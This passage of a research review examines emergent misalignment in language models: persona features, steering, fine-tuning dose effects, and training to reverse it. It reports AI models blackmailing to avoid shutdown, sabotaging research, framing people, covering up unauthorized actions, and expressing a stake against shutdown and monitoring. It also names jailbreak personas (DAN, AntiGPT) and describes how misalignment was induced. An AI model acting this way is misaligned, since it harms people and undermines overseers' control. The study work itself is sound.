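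The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, had the tenth-largest rise in activation. In web text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable people. One of the top passages is a transcript of wartime pilots laughing about firing at mansions. In conversations with the finished GPT-4o, it responds to offensive passages and to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the assistant to become a different character. A randomly chosen jailbreak of that kind activated the feature more than an ordinary instruction did about 96% of the time, and more than another kind of jailbreak did about 93% of the time.

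Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made 57% of its answers misaligned. When a user offered to grant the steered model one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The other features in the final ten had weaker effects:

| Feature added to the original GPT-4o | Text that activates it | Misaligned answers |
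|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotations from morally questionable people | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 23% |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 15% |
| Each of the other five | Mostly fiction, narration and harsh reviews | 6–9% |

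Steering with one direction from the base model can therefore produce about as much misalignment as fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad advice. But the team chose the greatest steering strength at which the model remained coherent, so the similar rates don't mean that fine-tuning moves the model equally far along this direction.

The sarcasm features make sense if fine-tuning raises the weight of every character who might have written the examples. Someone who gives terrible advice as a joke may write much the same answer as someone who wants to cause harm. Adding the toxic persona feature makes a model recommend illegal acts more often but doesn't increase its factual errors, while adding the sarcasm and satire feature does increase them. A model trained on bad advice both recommends illegal acts and makes factual errors, so the toxic persona feature alone can't account for all of the model's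 behavior.

### Why would training strengthen this feature?

The mixture formula suggests a check that requires no training. If a villain is more likely than the ordinary assistant to write the bad examples, then steering the original model towards the villain should make those examples more probable. When Wang and colleagues steered the model with the toxic persona feature, the loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost all the correct-advice datasets. Strengthening the feature is therefore one way for gradient descent to fit the bad examples, even if nothing else in the model changes.

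However, GPT-4o wrote the bad answers after being told to give wrong ones. The fine-tuned model might simply be copying an attitude GPT-4o expressed in those answers, in which case the examples would contain more of the malicious character than they appear to.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it supplies no answers to copy. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on insecure code and on health, legal and car advice. A second model scored each of o3-mini's attempts, rewarding inaccurate answers. Although o3-mini received only these scores, it became increasingly misaligned in several of the fields. The scores contain too little information to describe a malicious character, so o3-mini must already have had most of what it needed to behave like one.

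The team also tested versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that were post-trained without the safety data. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this version of GPT-4o about as misaligned as it made the ordinary one, and reinforcement learning made this version of o3-mini more misaligned than it made the ordinary one. Safety training is therefore very unlikely to be the source of the malicious persona.

o3-mini's written reasoning also changed. The original model often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training with rewards for wrong answers, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", or to AntiGPT or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), two characters that people use in jailbreaks. These names did not come from the reward, though a reasoning model's text is not a reliable record of its internal processing.

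### Losing the helpful assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, uses the same autoencoder to examine the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Strengthening some of these made the misaligned models behave well. Most of the ten that worked best respond to explanations, advice or the answers in question-and-answer text, which resemble what post-training teaches an assistant to write. One responds to sad news, and its connection with the assistant is less obvious.

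The feature that fell most was also the most effective one to restore. In web text, it responds to instructional writing and consumer advice, and in conversations it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with under 1% of answers incoherent. Restoring any of the others made the models less coherent. Like the Assistant Axis, this feature's direction must have existed in some form before post-training.

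Removing assistant features from the original GPT-4o did much less to make it malicious. Subtracting the strongest one made its answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". OpenAI concludes that the misaligned persona features drive misalignment, whereas the assistant features protect against it. One would expect this asymmetry from the mixture formula, because the personas' weights sum to 1. Lowering the Assistant's weight raises all the others in proportion, and most of those characters aren't villains. Training on bad advice specifically favours characters who would give it.

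The recovery may have occurred only because a strong push towards the prose of a consumer leaflet makes almost any answer harmless, whatever had made the model malicious. The result still shows that fine-tuning leaves the Assistant available, which fits the finding that a few hundred good examples can largely restore a misaligned model. But the loss of the assistant features is probably not the main cause of the misalignment, since subtracting them does little harm by itself.

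### How much depends on the method?

A feature can rise during fine-tuning without affecting the behaviour of interest, so ranking features by how much they rose may miss the ones that matter most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated how much each feature contributed to particular answers. They took a model trained on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to the same prompts. For each answer, they gave a feature with direction d the score:

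δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The score is high if the feature is unusually active and increasing it would make the answer more probable. Subtracting the score for the aligned answer from the score for the misaligned one gives the feature's contribution to the difference between the two answers.

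The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. The strongest feature increased misalignment by 53%. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it produces incendiary rhetoric. It was also the strongest feature for the apparently unrelated fault of endorsing a user's beliefs when the model shouldn't. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, which describes a tone more than a character. Evidently, not all the features that carry emergent misalignment correspond to personas, and which features researchers find depends on how they search.

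A partial replication in smaller models, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), found similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. One Llama feature responded to jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and one Qwen feature responded to fictional villains such as Sauron. Removing ten hand-picked features at a single layer reduced misalignment considerably in both models but did not eliminate it. The selected Llama features also rose a surprising amount after training on good data, though less than after training on bad data, so some of the rise may be a general effect of fine-tuning. The autoencoders used the finished assistants, so the replication can't show whether the features came from pretraining.

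### Inference and accumulation

Wang and colleagues chose their features by studying models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead identified a persona structure before any harmful fine-tuning, then tested whether fine-tuning depended on it. Nadaf's study compares two explanations of why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behavior more broadly.

The inference account restates the mixture formula and adds that the model uses the same representation of the writer for every subject, so if training on bad financial advice changes that representation, the model's answers about medicine or politics change too. On the accumulation account, the broad change is only a by-product of learning the narrow task and involves no inference about the writer.

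The accounts differ in three predictions. If inference is responsible, the link between the narrow examples and broad misalignment should exist before training begins. Removing the model's representation of the writer should also prevent the misalignment from spreading, whereas accumulated changes should be able to spread by other routes. Finally, the mixture formula implies that a fixed amount of bad data should cause more broad misalignment if it covers several subjects.

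Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer questions about medicine, finance, sport and code under a neutral instruction. The model then read each answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer.

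For each subject, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions, which define a subspace of the activations. The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 by chance. Some of this shared structure reflects writing style, which might be recognisable in a reckless writer whatever the subject, but most of it does not. When Nadaf built a similar structure from contrasts such as formal and casual writing, the shared persona structure overlapped with it by only 0.182.

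### Removing and adding the persona subspace

Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing a version of the persona subspace from its activations at three layers:

h ← h − QQᵀh

Here h is the activation and the columns of Q are the persona directions, up to four at each layer. Nadaf applied the removal to every token throughout training, then switched it off to test the model.

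| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% | 27.7% with no removal |
| Weight updates along the persona subspace blocked | 26.6% | 26.7% with no block |
| Persona subspace removed only after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 27.9% before removal |
| Persona direction added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% with a random direction |

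The first two rows are the main evidence for inference. Removing the persona subspace prevented misalignment on every group of test questions, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed almost nothing. The result held for a second pass through the data and for a model trained on dangerous sports advice.

In the last row, Nadaf did no fine-tuning. Adding the main persona direction to the original model at 10% of the typical activation length produced no misaligned answers. At 20% the misalignment rate was 5.6%, and at 30% it was 45.4%, higher than the fine-tuned model's rate, with 98% of the answers still coherent. At 50% almost all the answers became incoherent. This result is not very surprising alone, since the direction was built from descriptions of reckless, harmful writers. It is more useful in combination with the removal result, because the same subspace, fixed in advance,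 can both produce misalignment and prevent it.

Blocking weight updates along the subspace had no effect. This need not conflict with the removal result, because training can make a persona more active by changing weights elsewhere in the network, without changing the weights that write directly along the persona directions. The two interventions also used different training set-ups, one of which changed fewer kinds of weights, so each can be compared only with its own control.

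### Why the removal result is hard to interpret

Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed also failed to teach the model its narrow task. The model behaved as a reckless financial adviser in 90.2% of the relevant tests without the removal, but in 0.0% with it. Nadaf had required in advance that this rate fall by no more than 5 points. If the model learned nothing bad about finance, it had no narrow behavior to generalize, so the absence of broad misalignment is much weaker evidence about how that generalization works.

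A defender of the inference account could reply that being a reckless adviser is itself part of the character that the subspace represents. This is reasonable, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the possibility that removing the subspace prevents the model from representing any bad character. Nadaf scored the narrow and broad tasks on the same alignment scale, so anything that improved all the model's answers would have reduced measured misalignment on both.

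Another difficulty is that the persona directions were removed from the model's activations during training but restored for testing. The model might have learned bad behaviour that appears only when the directions are absent, much as an inoculated model can misbehave when its training instruction returns. Testing the trained model with the removal still in place would have checked this, but Nadaf lists no such condition.

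The random control only partly addresses these concerns. A random four-dimensional subspace typically contains about 0.08% of the squared length of an activation in Qwen's 5,120 dimensions. The persona subspace contains a much larger share, so removing it disturbs the model more. A fairer control would have removed an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace, but Nadaf did not run one.

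Removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Either the trained model also expresses misalignment in other ways, or the removal works less well at that stage. The ten features in the open-weight replication also had a partial effect. These results are much less encouraging for repairing a misaligned model than the fall from 27.7% to 0.0%.

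It is also unclear how widely the findings apply. Nadaf measured only one model, which had already been through post-training, so the origin of the persona subspace is unclear. The subspace overlaps considerably with the model's Assistant direction, but removing the part that doesn't overlap still prevented misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found that a similar removal reduced misalignment in two other sizes of Qwen. But in a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because training compensated for the steering.

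### Insecure code and the teaching control

The teaching control was the most direct evidence for inference in the original study, but the answers from Nadaf's models did not reproduce its result. Across 400 answers per model, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question. Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would change this measure. Insecure code pushed it further towards misalignment than the teaching version did in 69% of question groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets shared. Ordinary helpful conversations pushed it further towards misalignment than insecure code did.

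Most of the initial movement therefore does not depend on the writer's intent. Nadaf accepts that accumulation may explain this shared part, and attributes only the small additional difference to inference. The measure also moves towards misalignment under training that leaves a model well behaved, so its absolute level is weak evidence of how the model will act.

### Spreading the bad data over four subjects

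To test the third prediction, Nadaf kept the amount of bad data at about 230,000 tokens and either confined it to one subject or divided it among medicine, finance, sport and code. Because variety could have an effect of its own, Nadaf added two comparison models. The first was made by adding together the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes, each on one subject's share of the data. The second was trained on harmless data with the same variety and length.

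Training on the bad mixture raised the average log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128.2 nats. The combined weight changes raised it by 115.6 nats, and the harmless mixture by 115.2. The bad mixture's effect was therefore about 13 nats larger than either, as the inference account predicts, but this difference was well short of the 44 nats that Nadaf had set beforehand as a meaningful size.

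The result also depends on the measure. Training also made the aligned answers more probable, and when Nadaf took this into account, the bad mixture did worse than the combined weight changes by 9.2 nats, though it still beat the harmless mixture by 6.3. The four-subject model's answers were judged misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-subject models. That difference could easily be due to chance, and a model trained on only finance and code reached 41.0%. The data give some reason to doubt that spreading bad examples across subjects dilutes their effect, but they are weak evidence that each new subject makes the model more confident about the writer's character.

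### What mediation shows

An internal structure mediates a dataset's effect if the dataset changes behaviour by changing how the model uses that structure. There is good evidence that the toxic persona feature does this in GPT-4o. The feature came from the base model, becomes more active after harmful fine-tuning, and makes the bad examples more probable. Researchers can also raise or lower misalignment by adding or subtracting it. Nadaf adds to this evidence by choosing the structure in advance, but the loss of the narrow task in those experiments makes it less certain that fine-tuning needs that structure.

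These findings are evidence against the fine-tuning form of the concentrated account. If the broad trait came entirely from the 6,000 examples, we would not expect a direction from the base model to produce it in an assistant that had never been trained on them. The reinforcement-learning result is also hard to explain under that account, because the training provided scores but no malicious text.

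Any fine-tuning of a capable model probably works largely through structures the model already has, even when it teaches a new writing style or a preference for shorter answers. Someone who regards emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, as Li and colleagues do, could therefore accept the mediation results but deny that the structure is a character. Other researchers doubt that misaligned models share a single direction.

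Evidence of mediation is much less informative about the pretraining side of the hybrid account. The toxic persona feature probably comes from pretraining, since it is present in the GPT-4o base model, but steering can't show how many documents the model needed to learn it.

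## How little data is enough, and what kind?

If fine-tuning selects a persona the model already has, dataset size should matter less than how clearly each example points to one character. Researchers have tested this by changing the number of bad examples, mixing in good ones, and replacing the bad examples with documents that only describe the assistant.

### The number of examples

Betley and his colleagues trained some models on 500 different insecure-code examples, repeating them until the number of training steps matched a run on all 6,000. These models were less misaligned than models trained on the full set. The mixture formula gives one reason to expect this, since a second copy of an example adds no evidence about who wrote it. A simpler reason is that a model can memorise 500 answers without changing much else.

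Other kinds of data need fewer examples. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or the 6,000 insecure-code examples. They gave the models 320 prompts meant to provoke abuse, stereotypes or harmful advice, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.07 for the original models, 0.39 after the insecure code and 0.71 after the trivia. Going by the batch sizes, the trivia models also had only about 200 parameter updates, compared with about 18,000 for the code models. The scores exaggerate how often the models misbehave, because they count only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, but they leave little doubt that 800 examples of one kind can make a model's answers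 more harmful than 6,000 of another.

In the smallest dataset on record, ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, according to a 2023 study that Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) cite in a workshop talk on how misaligned traits develop during training. But a model can lose its safety training without becoming malicious, as the jailbroken model in the insecure-code study showed. The 90 answers based on Hitler's biography did change who the model claimed to be, but those answers fit almost nobody else.

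There is no general minimum number of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that compares fine-tuning datasets, uses only sets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result is less likely to come from too little data. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that 4,000 is a threshold.

### Diluting bad examples with good ones

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the examples gave subtly wrong health advice, or when three-quarters contained insecure code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples, when the measured misalignment rate was still zero.

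The mixture formula predicts a threshold of this kind. Suppose that each bad example provides b nats of evidence for the villain, that each good one provides g nats for the ordinary assistant, and that a share f of the examples is bad. After N examples, the villain's log-odds have changed by:

N[fb − (1 − f)g]

This is positive only if f is greater than g / (b + g). With thousands of examples, a small change in f around that point moves the villain from almost none of the weight to almost all of it. A threshold at exactly 25% would mean that a piece of bad health advice counted three times as much as a piece of good advice, and one at 75% would mean that secure code counted three times as much as insecure code. The real thresholds lie somewhere between the shares that Wang and colleagues tested, so they could be lower.

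The result at 5% fits this explanation less well. Below the threshold, the good examples should outweigh the bad ones and leave the villain less likely than before training, yet the toxic persona feature's activation rose. Perhaps we need to consider more characters than the villain and the ordinary assistant. Someone who usually gives good advice and occasionally gives terrible advice fits a 5% mixture better than either of them, and might activate the feature a little.

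Small amounts of harmful data can also have effects that the standard questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 recipes, of which 10, 20 or 30% were harmful, and all the harmful ones were for fish dishes. Mixing in harmless recipes suppressed open misalignment, but misaligned answers returned when the prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and they became more common as the harmful share rose. Similarly, a post on the forum LessWrong reports that signs of misalignment appeared in the activations when bad medical advice made up 5% of the data, but the best behavioural tests showed them only at 50% or more.

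Behaviour seems to change at a threshold, well after the change inside the model has begun. The shape of the curves is weak evidence for selection. Selection predicts this pattern, because the log-odds of the villain persona can rise for a long time before villainous answers become frequent enough to notice. But a judge that counts only clearly malicious answers will make almost any gradual change look like a threshold.

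### When misalignment appears during training

Stopping training early is another way to vary how much data a model sees. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 insecure-code examples, in 43 steps of up to 128 examples each. They saved copies during training and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest models apart from a DeepSeek base model, became more misaligned in each of two runs.

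In one DeepSeek run, the model stayed about as well aligned as its secure-code counterpart until step 8, then its alignment dropped sharply. By step 8 it had seen about 1,000 examples and already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. The average across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared was also 93%.

This order of events does not fit the simplest version of persona selection well. If a model learns to write insecure code by becoming a saboteur, it should become malicious as it learns to write the code. Here the model seems to have picked up a narrow habit first and changed character later. However, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a copy as safe when its difference from the secure-code copy was not statistically significant, so they could have missed a small early change. The pattern also did not hold for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on that data,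 on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could keep 90% of the task without the misalignment. Medical advice has more in common with questions about harm and safety than code does, which may explain part of the difference.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* casts some doubt on early stopping as a remedy. It tested 29 schedules for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) on one model and one subject. No schedule gave better broad alignment at an equal or lower training loss. Both results could be right if the loss keeps falling after the score on the coding task has levelled off.

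The learning rate also matters, even when the data stays the same. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the usual rate, and it kept 97.7% of its performance on the task while losing 76.5% of its misalignment. Under Bayes' rule, identical examples provide identical evidence, so the effect evidently depends on how far training moves the model as well as on the number of examples.

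### The smallest change to a model

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues tried to shrink the change to the model instead of the dataset. They used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and learn a small correction to them. In the smallest kind, with a rank of 1, the correction to a weight matrix W is the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + baᵀ

The correction can change the matrix's output only along the direction b, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches a. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, training adjusts 10,240 numbers, while the matrix itself contains 26 million.

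Turner's team produced emergent misalignment with one such adapter on a single matrix, and in models with only half a billion parameters. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. Emergent misalignment therefore probably doesn't need a model of over 200 billion parameters, the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest on the basis of insecure code.

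An adapter this small can store little of a new character's views on war, money and marriage, so it presumably works by making the model use what it has already learned. This is good evidence for the selection half of the hybrid account.

Turner and colleagues also found that the change was sudden. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes their result as a phase transition, in which the adapter learns the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. This fits a switch from one persona to another but doesn't establish one, because networks also change suddenly on tasks that involve no persona. Betley's team compared emergent misalignment to grokking, where a network trained on a small algorithmic task abruptly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its examples.

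### Does quick reversal support selection?

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on good examples. Within 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples), secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues, however, give the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

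The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, though both had lost nearly all their broad malice. We would expect this if retraining selects a persona, because health advice is good evidence that the speaker is a decent assistant but poor evidence about the speaker's code. If retraining only undid the earlier fine-tuning, the malice and the habit of writing insecure code should have faded together. This is one comparison in one model, but it is better evidence for selection than the speed of the reversal, which could just mean that fine-tuning is easy to undo.

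Gradient descent barely changes the weight of a persona when that weight is near zero. In the two-persona formula, the push at a weight of 20% is about 160 times as large as at 0.1%. A villain persona that produces a fifth of the responses should therefore be much easier to remove than it was to bring in, which makes the speed of its removal less surprising.

How complete the reversal looks depends on the test. Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on as many correct examples as bad ones. Average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 for the trivia models and from 0.39 to 0.24 for the code models, still far above the original 0.07. The full-size GPT-4.1 recovered best, falling from 0.80 to 0.18 after correct trivia, while the smallest code model did not improve. Taking the worst of ten answers detects a persona that now appears only rarely, which an average over ordinary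 answers can miss.

### Examples that appear only in the prompt

In *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, Nikita Afonin and colleagues put bad examples from a narrow domain in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports their misalignment rates as 2 to 17% for examples from medicine and security, and zero for insecure code.

As with role-play prompts, this is direct evidence of capacity but weaker evidence of what fine-tuning does. The model may just be continuing a run of bad answers, and the effect ends with the conversation.

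The zero for insecure code is consistent with the other dose results. Insecure code had to make up a larger share of the dataset than bad health advice did to cause misalignment in fine-tuned models, and it caused less of it. For a language model, a security flaw is apparently rather weak evidence of bad character, and thousands of examples compensate for that weakness.

### Describing the assistant instead of showing it

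A dataset can select a persona by describing its behaviour, without giving examples of it. In the 2023 Pangolin experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, training a model on statements that an assistant answers in German was enough to make the model answer in German when given that assistant's name. Marks and colleagues cite a later case in which researchers trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told or could infer that it was being evaluated.

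Marks and colleagues treat such documents as evidence about the Assistant, just as they treat sample replies. A description has the advantage of naming the trait, so the model doesn't have to infer what sort of speaker would have written a given reply. But the documents in both experiments stated the behaviour that the researchers then observed, so neither experiment shows that a description of one habit can produce a whole character.

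### *Teaching Claude Why*

In 2025, Anthropic found that models acting as agents in fictional dilemmas would sometimes misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

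| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | About 3 million | 19% |

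The surprising result is in the second row, where roughly 10,000 transcripts hardly helped, even though all of them showed the assistant passing up a temptation very like those in the tests. To get better replies, Kutasov and colleagues told the model writing the transcripts to be open, honest and respectful of rules, then deleted that instruction before training.

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, with no tools and no chance to misbehave. Training on this dataset matched the best result from test-like data with 1/28 of the tokens. The resulting model also generalised better, with the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, ahead of both models trained on test-like dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in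 unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct. On the persona account, the advice would be stronger evidence about which character is writing. Many characters would pass up a chance to blackmail someone, including one who never considered it, and the ordinary replies often just ignored the opportunity. Fewer characters would write a careful answer to somebody else's moral problem. In the appendix, good replies reduced misalignment more when they followed an instruction to be ruthless and stop at nothing, which fits this reading well. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, because decent behaviour is stronger evidence about a character who has been told to behave badly.

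The last row of the table shows the result of leaving out the final step in making the advice data. In that step, Claude was shown the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why) and rewrote each reply. Without these rewrites, training on advice barely improved on no training at all. The switch from acting to advising therefore can't explain the result, and most of the benefit came from the quality of the replies. Better replies may have helped because they were better evidence of a good character, or just because they were better lessons in moral reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

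### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. A large, well-constructed set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many dealt with difficult everyday conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

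Tice and colleagues had found stories about virtuous AIs much less effective than documents written around the test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues wrote their stories to portray a particular character, including its inner monologue, which may be why these stories worked better. They say they don't know whether this portrayal matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would be enough.

Documents also taught the constitution's content better than chats with the same material. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant confidently describes itself might teach it that the assistant makes things up.

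A model can know about a character without being disposed to act as it. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues read this as a sign that the models had not fully taken on the Claude persona. In a sabotage test, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse if the scenario gave the AI another name, because its safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the name.

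These document sets are large for data that selects a persona, and it is debatable whether they select one at all. Kutasov and colleagues describe the stories as shifting the range of personas that the base model represents. If so, the stories belong with pretraining data, because they add to the personas available for selection. The 3 million tokens of advice are a better example of a small dataset that selects a persona, and are close in size to the insecure-code dataset.

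### Small datasets that fail to select

Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, is less encouraging about this kind of training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. When he wrote this, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Opus 4.5.

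A selection account has to explain why some small datasets change a model's whole character and others change only one habit. The lack of a suitable persona is a poor explanation for at least one well-known case in which a dataset failed to change the whole character. Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a rate of about 42% for the same model after training on bad medical advice, so the persona was available and the code did not bring it out.

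In other cases, training may have selected the persona for only one setting. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is why the models fell back on older expectations about AIs when acting as agents. When they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the training environments, misbehaviour in the tests fell faster, even though the tasks never required the tools. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise finds that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar functional structure.

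Training can also select a character that the test doesn't detect. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active.

These explanations are all reasonable, but they were made after the results were known. To predict which datasets will fail, defenders of persona selection would have to measure beforehand how strongly each dataset favours a persona, for instance with the steering test that Wang and colleagues applied to bad advice. Two runs with equally strong evidence for a persona should then produce similar changes in character. GPT-4o's training at a reduced learning rate is already evidence against this, since the same insecure code taught it nearly all of the task but less than a quarter of the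 malice.

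## Do the traits that appear together form one character?

*A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that are correlated in pretraining data. If a small dataset selects one of these bundles, the untrained traits that appear should be the ones that accompany the trained trait in that data, and they should appear together.

The mixture formula gives "together" an exact meaning. If a persona lasts for a whole conversation, the chance of seeing two untrained traits B and C in the same conversation is:

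P(B and C) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(B) Pₖ(C)

Suppose a villain persona has a weight of 20% and always shows both traits, while no other persona shows either. Both traits then appear in the same 20% of conversations. If training had instead raised the two traits independently, each would still appear in 20% of conversations, but they would appear together in only 4%. Most studies measure each trait in separate conversations, so their averages would be the same in both cases.

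### Traits that share a date or a belief

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and his colleagues trained a model on archaic bird names, and it then answered that the United States had 38 states. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but 38 was correct from 1876 to 1889, so confusion alone would not explain the answer. These traits may reflect a period more than a person, however, since an encyclopedia from 1880 would contain the same bird names and the same number of states.

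In *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies having feelings, to say that it is conscious. The model then expressed several preferences that were not in the training data. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), it expressed dislike of having its reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy. It stayed cooperative on practical tasks, and the effects were smaller in two open models.

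Sentient machines in fiction often want these things, so the model could have taken the whole set from a character. But it could also have reached them by reasoning, since anyone who thinks an AI is conscious has a reason to care whether it is shut down. The bird names are better evidence that the model learned the traits together, because no such reasoning connects them to the number of states.

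### Creating a new bundle

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction with invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The researchers generated 1,000 documents about a character and trained models on them, mixed with ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 answers that showed only one of the habits and checked whether the models also showed the other.

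After training on both the documents and the answers, the untrained habit appeared in 23 to 93% of responses, across three characters and two models. It never appeared after training on either alone. For example, a model trained to explain science like a rubber duck told users to let their friendships drift away only if it had also been trained on the documents about Ducky. The hybrid account predicts this large interaction, although 1,000 documents added after pretraining were enough to create the bundle of traits.

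The effect also depended on which trait the training answers showed. One character, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. When the training answers showed an interest in chemistry or AI instead of quantum mechanics, at most 10% of the model's responses expressed a wish for conquest. However, the model may have learned some of this selectivity directly from the documents. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees, stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

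One result is hard to explain as the selection of a whole character. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who discourages friendships, as Ducky does, and also recommends whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style, but after fine-tuning on that style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses.

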